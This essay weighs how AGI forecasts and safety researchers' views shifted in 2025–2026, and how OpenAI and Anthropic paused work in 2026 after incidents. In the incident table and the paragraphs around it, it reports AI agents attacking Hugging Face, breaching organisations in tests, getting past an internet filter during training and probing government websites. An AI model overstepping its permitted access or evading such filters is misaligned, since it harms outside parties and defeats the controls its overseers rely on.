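AI executives toned down their talk of AGI in 2025. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term was not useful (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*).

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post, urges readers to rethink the case for imminent AGI. According to the post, the expected date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2030 to 2033 during 2025. The shift took place over most of a year, so we can't tell from it how much GPT-5 contributed. In July 2026, Metaculus listed October 2032 as the expected date for the first general AI system. If this is the question the post refers to, the forecast had moved only a few months earlier, even though models had become much stronger over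 the year.

For MIT Technology Review's collection on AI hype, Obsolete's author interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most said they expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought a year earlier, but they still wanted stronger regulation. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Stuart Russell said the case for worrying about AI "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought many people should be working on the problem if AGI was possible within even 30 years.

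These interviews are direct evidence against the idea that a later forecast makes committed safety researchers give up. They are less informative about newcomers and donors, who may be more easily discouraged. Committed researchers have careers and reputations that depend on the problem, so their persistence doesn't show that they were right.

### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models could do more than the companies had intended to allow. Both paused some of their work.

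| Announced or reported | What had happened | What the company stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached its "critical" risk level | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Some training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
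| 31 August | Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests | Hacking tests with outside parties, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
| By 25 September | An OpenAI agent had got past an internet filter during training | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |

Reuters reported the first pause in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). OpenAI described the next in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Accounts of OpenAI's last pause differ. The Press Trust of India linked it to the internet filter in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government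 websites over the summer.

The pauses are on record. The incidents probably caused them, given how soon the pauses followed and how the companies explained them, although lawsuits and bad publicity were also good reasons to stop. No similar record exists of a company or government changing its safety work because LLMs had proved too limited to be dangerous. Such a change could be harder to detect, since companies announce pauses but nobody announces a safety grant they decided not to make. The pauses also concerned the companies' own training and tests, so they don't show whether anyone spent more on safety research.

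Governments reacted less consistently than the companies. In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, and *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) still described his approach as accelerationist. But in June, according to Freedom Bunker, his Commerce Department had cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models on national security grounds. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. By the autumn, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. The Commerce Department acted before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot explain its decision. The attack and the approaching midterm elections may both have contributed to the Senate talks.
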